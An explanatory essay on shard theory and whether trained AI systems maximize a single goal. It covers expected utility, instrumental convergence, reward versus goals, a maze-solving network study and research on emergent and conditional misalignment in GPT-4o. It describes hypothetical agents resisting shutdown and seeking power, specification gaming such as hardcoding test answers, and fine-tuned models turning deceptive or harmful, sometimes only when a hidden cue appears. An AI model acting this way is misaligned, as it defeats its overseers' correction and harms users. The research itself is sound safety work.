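# Shard theory and the case for AI systems that do not maximize a single goal

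## What maximizing means, and why its absence would matter

Shard theory is a hypothesis about how a system that learns from rewards comes to have values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who research AI alignment (how to make AI systems want what people intend them to want), set it out in 2022. According to the theory, rewards strengthen the computations that led up to them, and over time this builds many separate values, called shards. Each shard influences decisions in the situations that activate it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a friendship shard that draws a person towards a friend who is nearby. An agent with many such values need not be pursuing any single quantity that underlies them all.

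Shard theory bears on AI risk because some of the best-known arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic assume an agent that maximizes, meaning it pushes one measure of success as high as it can. If training tends to produce something else, those arguments may apply only weakly or not at all. Some writers go further and hope for capable AI that acts more like a person of good character.

### Utility and expected utility

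A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. The numbers make it possible to compare acts whose results are uncertain. For each act, multiply the utility of every outcome by the probability that the act leads to it, then add up the products:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and an expected-utility maximizer picks the act with the largest sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has an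 expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 4, so a maximizer takes it.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

So the walker should take it. Now change the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8. The order of preference is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, and the advice flips. A utility function therefore has to record how large the gaps between outcomes are as well as their order. (Doubling all the numbers, or adding 7 to each, would change no decision.)

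Maximizing expected utility does not restrict what an agent may care about. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners can do it as well as a miser can, and one utility function can include many goods. The demanding requirement is that a single function must settle every choice. According to Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), this means the agent ranks its prospects on one fixed scale, regardless of what other options are available and what it chose earlier. It also has to put every good on that scale. There may be no answer to whether the life of an ascetic monk contains more good than the life of a happy libertine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows, but anyone who assigns utilities to the two lives has to give one. The encyclopedia's companion entry on rivals to expected utility (2022) lists such incommensurable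 goods among four major challenges to expected utility theory, which is still the prevailing theory of how to choose means to ends rationally. The theory does worse as a description of people, whose choices it mispredicts in many real situations.

The maximizer in arguments about AI is an outcome maximizer, an agent that picks whatever action it expects to score highest on one fixed utility function over states of the world. The definition includes no point at which an outcome is good enough. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, illustrates this with a machine whose only goal is the modest one of making 32 paperclips. After making them, the machine might have miscounted. Suppose it is 99.99% sure of the count and another inspection would raise that to 99.999%. The gain is tiny, but if no other action offers a larger one, the machine keeps inspecting and gathers resources to continue.

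### Why one open-ended goal leads to power

Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals give an agent reason to seek resources, survival and freedom from interference. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if it has no fear of death, because it cannot fetch coffee while it is off. It should also resist changes to its goal, since a later version with a different goal would fetch less coffee. Matter, energy and computing power are useful for nearly any project, and for an open-ended goal such as calculating digits of pi, more of them always means more digits. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described such tendencies as drives that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom concluded that the pi machine might cooperate with people while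 doing so helped it calculate digits, then act against them once it expected to calculate more in a world without people.

Tarsney's formal treatment of power-seeking depends a good deal on maximizing. Tarsney draws a utility function at random, to represent ignorance of what the agent wants, assumes that the agent maximizes its expected value, and asks whether the agent will probably prefer options that give it more power. The answer is a qualified yes. Without knowing the agent's goals, it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives the agent more power, so the result predicts less than one might expect, though it predicts more when absolute or near-absolute power is within reach. Tarsney calls the assumption of expected-utility maximization substantive and doubts the usual argument for it, which is that agents that violate the theory expose themselves to sure losses and so are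 eliminated.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes a different step, Bostrom's move from the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals to the claim that many intelligent agents will pursue them. Agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many projects, but Thorstad wouldn't necessarily rob a bank given the chance to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe also requires agents that want power so much, and mind the consequences so little, that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it.

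The bank example doesn't separate shards from utility functions, because a maximizer whose utility function gave heavy weight to other people's welfare would also leave the bank alone. The two kinds of agent can behave differently when the weights are wrong. Thorstad describes a case called rapid swamping, in which an agent values some goal so strongly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. An outcome maximizer with those weights would disempower humanity, because the total value would be higher. An agent whose concern for people steers it away from such plans while it is still thinking might never calculate that total. One of the main disputes is whether a very capable agent could keep avoiding such plans in this way. Thorstad mentions the doubt about whether AI systems optimize goals in the first place, but sets it aside.

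### How reinforcement learning works

The claim that training produces something other than a maximizer concerns reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. OpenAI's introductory guide, *Key Concepts in RL*, defines the basic terms. An agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In modern systems, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. After each action, the training process issues a reward, which is just a number. The return is the sum of the rewards from a whole run of actions, often with later rewards counting for less.

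The training algorithm then updates the network's weights. In the most common family of methods, it calculates how much better or worse an action turned out than the policy's average from the same position. It changes the weights slightly so that actions that did better than average become more likely in similar situations, and actions that did worse become less likely. Working out which of the network's many computations should change is called credit assignment. After a very large number of updates, a network that performed badly at first can end up playing Go or controlling a robot.

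The guide describes the agent's goal as maximizing its return, and notes that people often say a policy is "trying to maximize reward". That phrase accurately describes the engineers' search for the policy with the highest expected return. It is easily mistaken for a claim about what the trained network wants, which would need separate evidence.

### Reward, goal and grader

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) uses the example of a robot that learns to put away trash while a person rewards it by pressing a button. The reward is the signal the button sends, which changes the robot's weights. When training ends, the person can throw the button away and the robot will still put away trash.

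The robot's goal is whatever it steers towards after training. That could be trash in the can, a floor that looks clear, or the pressing of the button, because all of these occurred together in training and the same rewards would have favoured any of them. If the robot instead earned reward by reaching an object that happened to be the only red thing around, training would select for reaching red things exactly as strongly as for getting reward. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected for the spread of genes but did not produce creatures that aim to spread them. The comparison shows that we can't infer that an agent's goal is reward from the fact that training selected for reward, though it can't show what any particular robot's goal is.

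A grader, which comes in at a different moment, is any procedure, human or machine, that scores a proposed plan, such as a program that predicts how tidy the room will be if the robot starts with the kitchen. The robot might use such scores to choose what to do without caring about them for their own sake. Turner's *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022) gives the human example of someone who thinks of a few plans, checks which one feels best and goes with it. That person uses a gut feeling to choose, but isn't looking for the plan that would produce the strongest possible gut feeling. An agent whose motive was to get high scores would be a grader-optimizer. The same scoring program may supply rewards during training and rank candidate plans afterwards, which is partly why people confuse the two roles.

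Turner also made a bolder prediction, that agents trained in this way would not come to care mainly about reward, but has since given up one of the arguments for it. The argument was that an agent early in training doesn't know what reward is, so training cannot strengthen thoughts about it. That assumption fails for language models, which learn from large amounts of text, some of it about reward, before any reinforcement begins. In a later essay on reward hacking, Turner gives direct reward-seeking a higher probability than in 2022 but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. Turner also distinguishes reward-seeking from specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of a task by an unintended route, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of computing them. Models often do this and it earns reward, but it doesn't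 show whether reward was the motive, and Turner admits that nobody yet has a reliable test for that.

### The chain of claims

A virtue, such as honesty, is a stable disposition to notice, care about and act on a certain kind of reason across situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* adds that a virtue goes deeper than a habit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* gives the example of someone who is kind throughout her life because that is her character, not because she wants to maximize utility.

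The hope for AI of good character connects this idea to shard theory through four claims:

1. Training by reinforcement yields contextual values, which is another name for shards.
2. An agent with such values does not maximize any one outcome.
3. Contextual values can resemble virtues.
4. They stay that way as the agent grows more capable and reflects on what it values.

Researchers can at least partly check the claim about training by studying trained networks. If it proved false of today's methods, a designer who liked the rest of the argument could still look for methods that made it true.

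The inference from contextual values to an agent that doesn't maximize is weaker than it looks, and one of the doubts comes from within the research program. *Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022), an overview written with feedback from Pope and Turner, presents shards as what utility functions look like in agents too limited to hold a complete one. Udell writes that if an agent's shards bargained with one another perfectly, the result would resemble maximizing a blended utility function. On that reading, a shard-based agent is a partly formed maximizer.

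Comparing shards to virtues is difficult because a shard is active in some situations and inactive in others, whereas a person who is honest only at work does not have the virtue of honesty. A virtue-like shard would have to respond to a very wide range of situations.

The claim about capability and reflection matters most for AI risk, because the systems that worry people most are the ones that can examine and improve themselves. Omohundro argued that these systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. If he is right, the other claims in the chain could hold for current systems and fail for their successors. Bostrom is more guarded about a related question, whether an intelligent agent has reason to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs about probabilities. He finds no strong general reason, since removing them takes effort and an agent that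 does not expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies may lose little by keeping them.

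## How reinforcement could build values tied to situations

Pope and Turner worked out shard theory for people before applying it to AI, because people are the only known general intelligences that learn to care about things in the world. They start from three assumptions about the brain. First, the cortex, the folded outer layer where most complex thinking happens, learns nearly everything from scratch. Genes may fix its large-scale layout, but its local connections start out roughly random. Second, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and corrects its mistakes, which gradually gives it a world model, an internal picture of what exists and what leads to what. Third, the brain does reinforcement learning, in which simple inborn circuits issue rewards that strengthen the thoughts that came before them.

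Pope and Turner infer that genes cannot install most values directly. For example, genes can't wire an adult's concept of death to fear, because the concept sits somewhere in a learned network that no gene could specify in advance. Evolution therefore has to work mostly through rewards and the way the brain learns. This explanation has gaps. Someone who regrets a drunken text seems to receive a penalty for it, yet no gene can detect text messages, and Pope and Turner admit that they don't know how the brain computes the penalty.

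### A baby and a juice pouch

Suppose genes build a circuit that issues a reward when sugar touches a hungry baby's tongue. The baby happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and sips from it. The reward strengthens whatever led to the sip, which at this stage is little more than a reflex to move an arm towards a juice pouch in the middle of the visual field. A pouch behind the baby has no effect, because the baby cannot yet keep track of things it doesn't see.

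Later, the baby knows there is a juice pouch behind it and happens to turn around. It sees the pouch, and its existing reflex makes it grab the juice. The reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab, so the baby becomes more likely to turn around when it believes juice is behind it. Its behavior around juice now depends on what it believes as well as on what it sees.

A crude planner comes next. By predicting its own sensations, the baby has already learned what its movements bring about, so rewards can build a rule such as "if this movement would bring a pouch into view, make it". A baby that turns towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back to the juice may end up with neither, so learning tends to remove that kind of dithering. (Pope and Turner compare the way several active values settle on one plan to bidding.)

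By now the rewards for drinking juice have built a cluster of computations, the juice shard, that steers the baby towards juice in many situations. Pope and Turner stress that the shard is about juice and not about the sugar signal. The computations that ran just before each reward dealt with pouches, arms and turning round. None of them was about setting off the sugar circuit, so the reward had no such computation to strengthen. Years later the same person might learn that an electrode implanted in the brain could set off the circuit directly. If they like juice and understand what the implant would do, they can foresee drinking less juice afterwards, so the juice shard weighs against the operation.

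This account depends on credit assignment picking out roughly the right computations, which a primitive circuit would do badly. In *Shard Theory*, Udell suggests that such a circuit might strengthen whatever computations ran during the last thirty seconds, except those already running before then. When a lollipop reaches a baby's mouth, this rule strengthens the reach for a bright red disk, the crying that brought the lollipop close enough, and any stray twitch. Later rewards build on the crying and reaching, which become linked, but not on the twitches, which don't reliably come before sugar. Udell concludes that a simple learner will pick up every stand-in for reward that it can represent and that slightly increases its reward, rather than settling on one, so a single reward signal could produce many values.

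Friendship could begin in much the same way. In CHAI's summary, a friend's smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

### One policy update, worked through

Policy-gradient methods, the most common family of reinforcement methods, give this idea an exact form. Take an agent that can either reach or wait. It represents each situation by a list of numbers x, one for each feature present, such as something red or something within arm's length. Each action b has its own list of weights θ_b, and its score is θ_b · x, the sum of each weight times the matching feature. The policy turns scores into probabilities:

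π(b given x) = exp(θ_b · x) / Σ exp(θ_c · x), summing over all actions c

After the agent acts and receives reward R, the weights for each action change by

Δθ_b = α × R × (I_b − π(b given x)) × x

Here α is the step size, and I_b is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the other.

Suppose the weights start at zero, so both actions have probability 0.5. The situation has five equally strong features, scaled so that x · x = 1. The agent reaches and gets a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, the update raises the score for reaching by 0.5 and lowers the score for waiting by 0.5. The scores now differ by 1, so the probability of reaching becomes 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

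In any other situation, the gap equals the overlap between the two lists of features. If the new situation has five features and shares one of them, the gap is 0.2 and the probability of reaching rises only to about 0.55. If it shares none, the probability does not change.

| Features shared with the rewarded situation | Probability of reaching after one reward | After two |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.73 | 0.82 |
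| One in five | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |

So a reward has its largest effect in situations like the one where it arrived. This is the core of the claim that learned values depend on context. Early luck also affects what the agent learns, because an agent that now reaches 73% of the time has fewer chances to discover that waiting would have brought more reward. However, the example doesn't show which situations count as alike. A deep network learns its own features, and two scenes that look similar to a person may share few of them.

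### What follows about reward

Turner's argument that reward is not what a trained agent aims at rests on the role of R in an update of this kind. R scales the change but is not one of the features, and the agent doesn't need to represent it. Turner's example is going out for pizza with friends. Beforehand, a person thinks that it will be fun to see their friends and that the shop is nearby, and at the till they reach for their wallet. The taste of the pizza brings reward, which makes these thoughts and actions more likely in similar situations. The person becomes more inclined to have pizza with friends. They would become more inclined to pursue reward only if thoughts about reward had helped lead them to the pizza.

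Turner concludes that designers should ask which computations a given series of rewards will strengthen, instead of writing a reward function as if it recorded how good each outcome is and then worrying about what happens when an agent maximizes it.

Some well-known theorems prove that certain learning algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward, which seems to conflict with this account. Turner answers that the proofs assume an agent that explores thoroughly. If a drug on the other side of the world carries an enormous reward, an algorithm that meets the proofs' conditions will eventually lead the agent to fetch it. A real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself, and one that never tries the drug is never reinforced for taking it. People can also refuse a reward because they foresee its effects. *Shard Theory* uses the example of heroin, which most people refuse,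 knowing how strongly it acts on the reward system, because they expect the habit to crowd out everything else they value.

An agent could still learn to seek reward. Suppose that one of the five features in the worked example is the agent's prediction that a reward is coming. The update ties that feature to reaching as strongly as it ties the other four, so in a new situation that shares only the prediction, the probability of reaching will rise to 0.55. If the agent is trained on many tasks, each task will have its own features, but the prediction of reward could be present in all of them. Its influence could therefore keep growing across tasks, while the other features gain influence only in their own settings. Turner raised this possibility in 2022. It is more serious for language models, which already contain information about reward.

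Turner's argument also has a limited range, because he wrote it for policy-gradient methods. An agent programmed to search for the plan with the highest predicted reward does aim at reward. People also care somewhat about reward. Turner guesses that most of them would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, thinks broad training will push agents towards reward more strongly than Turner allows. As tasks become more varied, fewer things coincide perfectly with reward, so he expects training to weed out agents that pursue imperfect substitutes for it. Turner replies that training can act only on what an agent does. If a game awarded a million points for a glitch that took 300 exact moves to trigger, an agent that never made those moves would never be updated by that reward. Game-playing agents often fall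 well short of the highest possible score even on the games they trained on. Turner's reply defeats the claim that reinforcement must produce reward-seekers, but Chan's worry is about a tendency, and experiments are needed to show how strong it is.

### The evidence from human behaviour

Pope and Turner support their account with familiar facts about people, including one drawn from Peter Singer's thought experiment about a child drowning in a pond. They suppose that most people would ruin their shoes to save the child, yet few give what the shoes cost to save a child far away. They explain this difference by saying that people were mostly rewarded for helping children face to face, perhaps by the child's smile. The resulting value is therefore strongest when a child is in view, weaker when a person merely knows about the child, and weaker still when they know only that people somewhere are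 suffering.

People respond less to the number of lives at stake than they should if each life counts equally. Pope and Turner suggest that the amount people will pay to protect children may grow logarithmically, with each tenfold increase in the number of children adding the same fixed amount. They attribute this to people's values rather than to bad arithmetic, because rewards for helping one person at a time would never have built a value that multiplied with the number of people helped. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, an introductory article from outside shard theory, also lists emotions that don't scale with numbers among the reasons people do less good than they could. But it also says that most people struggle with expected value and opportunity costs. Someone who never does the calculation might ignore the numbers whatever their values were, so insensitivity to numbers is weak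 evidence for shards in particular.

Projection bias is the tendency to choose for one's future self as if one's present state will last. For example, people who have just eaten are more likely to pick fruit for later, even if they will be hungry by then. Pope and Turner think this happens because eating weakens cravings, so more deliberate values have more influence on the choice. They doubt the more obvious explanation, that people mispredict their own appetite, because many adults know they will crave a candy bar later. Asking people to predict their cravings before they choose would help to distinguish the two explanations.

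Some shoppers stay out of the sweets aisle so that they won't buy sweets. Shard theory explains this better than a single fixed goal does. An agent that maximized some fixed mixture of sweetness, leisure and health would make the same decision about buying sweets whether or not it walked down the aisle. The detour makes sense if the sight of sweets activates a value that is otherwise inactive. An economist could still describe the shopper as a maximizer by including the effort of resisting among the things the shopper wants to avoid.

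All of these explain things people already knew, and a flexible enough theory can explain almost anything after the fact. Pope and Turner try to show that their theory has limits by inventing a false claim, that tall sunflowers make people timid, and arguing that no plausible history of rewards would produce such a value. A sceptical reader replied that such a history would be easy to make up. Turner thinks the theory is easier to test through its assumptions, because a person's present values depend on a long history of rewards that nobody has recorded.

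Pope and Turner report an experiment on pigeons that seems to conflict with their explanation of the sunk cost fallacy (persisting with something because of what one has already put into it). When a reader asked how simple rewards could give rise to romantic jealousy, Turner didn't know. According to *Shard Theory*, people get better with age at learning from their mistakes, sometimes long after the event and without new punishment. A crude inborn circuit has no access to an adult's improved understanding, so it shouldn't be any better in adulthood than in childhood at working out which thoughts or actions led to a mistake. Udell thought puzzles like this might well falsify the theory.

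### Genes and the blank slate

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objects that shard theory revives the blank slate, the idea that experience shapes nearly all of the mind. His evidence is heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with their genetic differences, measured from 0 to 1. A 2015 analysis of studies covering more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 0.49 across 17,804 traits. The figure for political values is about 0.4, and moral attitudes, religious belief and tastes in food are also heritable. The home that children share usually explains little of the difference between people. Miller argues that if genes supplied a few simple rewards and experience did the rest, genetic influence should fade as people grow up. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 0.2 in infancy to about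 0.8 in adulthood.

Pope was surprised by the charge because he had guessed that genes account for about half the variation in values. Genes can affect values through rewards. People born with different reward circuits will find different things rewarding all their lives, so genetic influence can grow over time. A child whose temperament would suit authoritarian politics can't hold authoritarian views before hearing of them, but an adult has had time to come across them and like them. A cortex that learns from scratch can also have regions that differ from the start, because genes can set them up to learn different kinds of pattern.

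We can't use heritability figures to choose between the two accounts, because both predict that values will run in families. Fuentes and Bird (2022), in *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure of complex human behavioral processes*, argue that heritability is only a correlation, and that it measures neither the relative contributions of nature and nurture nor the amount of variation that genes cause.

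Miller's other point, which is harder to answer, is that evolution never has to locate a finished concept in an adult brain. It keeps whichever genes build brains that work, as it did for hearts and eyes, and those genes can rely on regular features of the environment. Lungs need air to develop properly, but it would be odd to say that they learn their structure from it. A fear or a preference might likewise develop in every normal childhood without any particular history of rewards. Pope counters that the genome, at about 3 billion base pairs, is too small to hold most of what a brain contains, but Turner points out that a short program can generate a large structure.

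Evidence that a specific value appears reliably in people who never received the rewards supposed to produce it would weaken shard theory more than any heritability figure. If the theory described people badly, it would lose its main example, but, as Chan notes, it could still describe artificial networks well, because they begin with random weights and have no evolved instincts.

### Other kinds of learning, and older theories

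Psychologists have known for a century that rewards tie behaviour to situations. Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at the sound of a metronome, and Skinner's rats learned to press levers for food. More recently, people who had earned money by spotting circles of a certain colour later noticed that colour faster, and the effect was stronger in those who released more dopamine. Rishika, a cognitive science graduate who compared shard theory with this research, finds that it captures conditioning well but leaves out much else about how people learn. People copy others from infancy, and they adopt plans because someone explained them. Someone on a diet can want juice but drink water because of an article they once read. Conditioning can also work without any concept of the thing desired, whereas the juice shard is supposed to attach to the baby's concept of juice.

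Pope and Turner acknowledge that their account leaves out imitation, culture and moral reasoning. This matters for the hope of building AI with good character. If people get their principles mostly from example, teaching and argument, the juice pouch case explains how they acquire appetites better than how they become honest.

Rishika also doubts the claim, which Chan attributes to some shard theorists, that a learner's design makes little difference to its values. A dog with a human's experiences would surely not end up with human values. Defenders answer that a dog has different rewards and abilities, so it could never have the same experiences. That is reasonable, but it limits the claim to learners with equal rewards and abilities, which different designs rarely have.

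Another complaint is that the true parts of shard theory are old and the new parts are confused. Neuroscientists already describe the brain of the lamprey, a parasitic fish, as a set of regions competing for control of its muscles, and behavioural economists have long argued that people construct many preferences on the spot. One critic added that new terms such as "shard" make the older research harder to find. Turner has complained of hearing "everyone already knew this" from people who didn't seem to understand the idea. Many machine-learning researchers do assume that networks are bundles of shallow rules of thumb, but Turner claims that such rules interlock and build up into intelligence. If shard theory is unoriginal, it could still be true, but the human evidence would support the older theories just as much, and shard theory would need predictions of its own to justify it.

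Chan's appraisal, published in December 2022, divides the program into nine claims and raises doubts about each, while praising the program's ambition. The most basic problem is that nobody has defined a shard precisely or given a procedure for finding one in a network, so two researchers could disagree about how many shards the same network contains. Chan accepts that capable agents have world models and that the order of early experiences can affect what they learn, but doubts that designers could reliably produce the values they want by choosing the rewards. In one set of tests, small networks learned a simple kind of arithmetic from identical data with identical settings, but reached somewhat different internal solutions because their random starting weights differed. Learning arithmetic is very different from acquiring values, but if training is that sensitive to chance, it could be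 very hard to predict what an agent will care about.

Chan urged the team to look for shards in small trained agents. Turner had meanwhile grown tired of arguing about the theory without even having confirmed that real networks develop several values tied to situations. He began experimenting on a network that had learned to solve mazes.

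## What trained networks reveal about the goals they learn

The maze network was one of fifteen that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained in earlier work on how agents learn unintended goals. A mouse starts at the bottom left of a maze. At each step, the network receives a picture of the whole maze and picks the mouse's move. Reaching a piece of cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the run. Training covered 100,000 mazes and 200 million steps. For the network that Turner's group mainly studied, the cheese always lay within the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner during training, so seeking cheese and heading for the corner earned almost the same reward.

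Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested what the network did when the cheese could be anywhere. In some mazes the mouse went to the cheese, and in others it went to the top right corner instead. They examined about 5,200 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. Always guessing that the mouse would get the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was near the corner, a short walk from the fork, or close to the fork in a straight line.

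The cheese's position relative to the corner mattered most. In the group's earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese in one maze but won't make a two-square detour in another, where the cheese is farther from the corner. This fits the idea that a reward has its largest effect in situations like the one in which the network received it.

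Turner had predicted the straight-line effect before the project began. An agent that cared only about reaching cheese quickly would respond to the number of steps to it, but a value activated by seeing cheese should respond to how near the cheese looks. The group's later statistics supported this effect less strongly than the other two. The network's architecture could also explain it, because most layers pass information only between neighbouring parts of the picture, so distant cheese may have less influence. The group had also expected a mouse far from the corner to be less drawn to cheese. The first analysis found the opposite, but that result later turned out to be a statistical artifact.

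### Editing the mouse's goals

Halfway through, the network produces 32,768 numbers, called activations, arranged in 128 grids called channels. Each grid works as a coarse map of the maze. The group found eleven channels whose high values followed the cheese when the group moved it. To check what these channels did, the group replaced their activations with ones from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the location of the cheese, along with a little other information.

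Raising a single activation often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze, though this worked less well for parts far from its usual route to the corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other cheese-seeking circuits that the group did not find.

They also recorded the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference as the mouse moved made it mostly ignore the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner strengthened the corner's pull, and the two edits did not interfere with each other when combined. That suggests the two pulls are at least partly separate. But adding the cheese difference did not strengthen the pull of the cheese, and subtracting the corner difference did not weaken the pull of the corner.

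One reader objected that the channels might encode a belief about where the cheese is rather than a desire for it. Turner replied that a motivation has to consist of simpler parts that are not themselves motivations, and that cheese-seeking is a circuit that locates the cheese and draws the mouse there. That seems right about the circuit as a whole, but an agent with one fixed goal would also need to represent where the cheese is, so the evidence for several goals comes mainly from the mouse's behaviour and from the separate edits.

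The mouse sometimes went to neither the cheese nor the top right, and the group concluded that its goals were more complex than reaching those two places. The group had also picked this network because it pursued an unintended goal, so its behaviour is not evidence of how common such goals are.

The maze study is a modest success for shard theory, which led Turner to look for several situation-dependent goals and to guess one of the things that would activate them. The study is weak evidence about agents that plan, because the network has no memory and chooses each move from one picture. It cannot compare two plans or detect that it keeps switching goals, so the study can't show whether an agent able to do those things would keep both goals.

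### A narrow fault that spreads

Language models provide a harder test. They first learn to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws nobody had asked for. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

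If training built only local habits, the model should have become worse at secure coding and changed little elsewhere. The broad change also depended on what the flawed code implied. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the effect disappeared when the training requests said the code was for a security course, although the code was nearly identical.

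Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with other kinds of bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, measured on 44 test prompts, and the matching sets of correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones.

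They then tried reinforcement learning, which is closer to the process shard theory describes. A grader rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving incorrect answers. Broad misalignment appeared again, and was stronger in a version without safety training. A reward contains far less information than a written example, so the team suspected that training had drawn on something already in the model.

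To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into simpler components called features. One feature, which they interpreted as a toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives similar evidence from a small set of activation directions that existed before fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the model without fine-tuning raised it as high as 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that matched such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

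The policy update in the reach-or-wait example can produce this kind of spread because a reward affects any situation that shares a feature with the rewarded one. Fine-tuning on examples works similarly, with the example answer in place of the rewarded action. If a feature for malicious characters helps produce flawed code, training will strengthen the link between that feature and the model's answers, and the feature can also affect conversations about medicine or money.

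*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) helps explain why the model doesn't just learn to write bad code. The researchers found that a model can learn to be bad at only one thing, but they had to add a penalty to the training to make it do so. Being bad across the board was easier to learn, and this general solution fitted the training data better and held up better when they disturbed it.

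Shard theory can accommodate emergent misalignment only once we know which features the model uses, and the theory doesn't specify them. In a survey that Soligo and colleagues describe, experts also failed to predict the effect. The result counts against any version of the theory in which values stay close to the situations that produced them. It also suggests that values can come from other people's writing, a source that the example of the baby and the juice pouch leaves out, because the model had learned the villain character from such writing before it received any reward.

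The effect is less universal than the early studies suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, and larger models were more susceptible. It appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier often avoided it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it varied from question to question, and that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predicted where it would appear. Measured rates also depend on who judges the answers and the threshold they use, according to earlier work reviewed in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

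### Bad behaviour that waits for a cue

Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such repairs can leave the bad behaviour in place but confined to certain situations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The models then looked almost entirely well behaved on the usual test questions, but many of their answers were misaligned when the researchers asked the same questions and told them to format their answers like code.

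| Model | Usual questions, up to 90% insecure code in training | Code format, 20% insecure code | Code format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on recipes that were harmful only if they contained fish. When a fifth of the recipes were harmful, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the team rewrote the questions to mention fishing or the sea, the model gave misaligned answers to some of them, up to 8.7% of the time on one question. These answers went well beyond bad recipes. When the team instead trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, prompts that resembled code could still produce misaligned answers.

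This is much closer to what we would expect from shard theory. The same network behaves like two different characters, and a cue from training determines which one appears. The maze mouse had a small set of things it might head for, whereas the fish cue changes how the model answers questions about money or boredom. Evidently, a narrow cue can activate a value that has very general effects. Dubiński and colleagues trained on examples without using rewards, so their results support the idea of contextual values more than they support the shard account of how rewards build them.

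### When models learn to cheat

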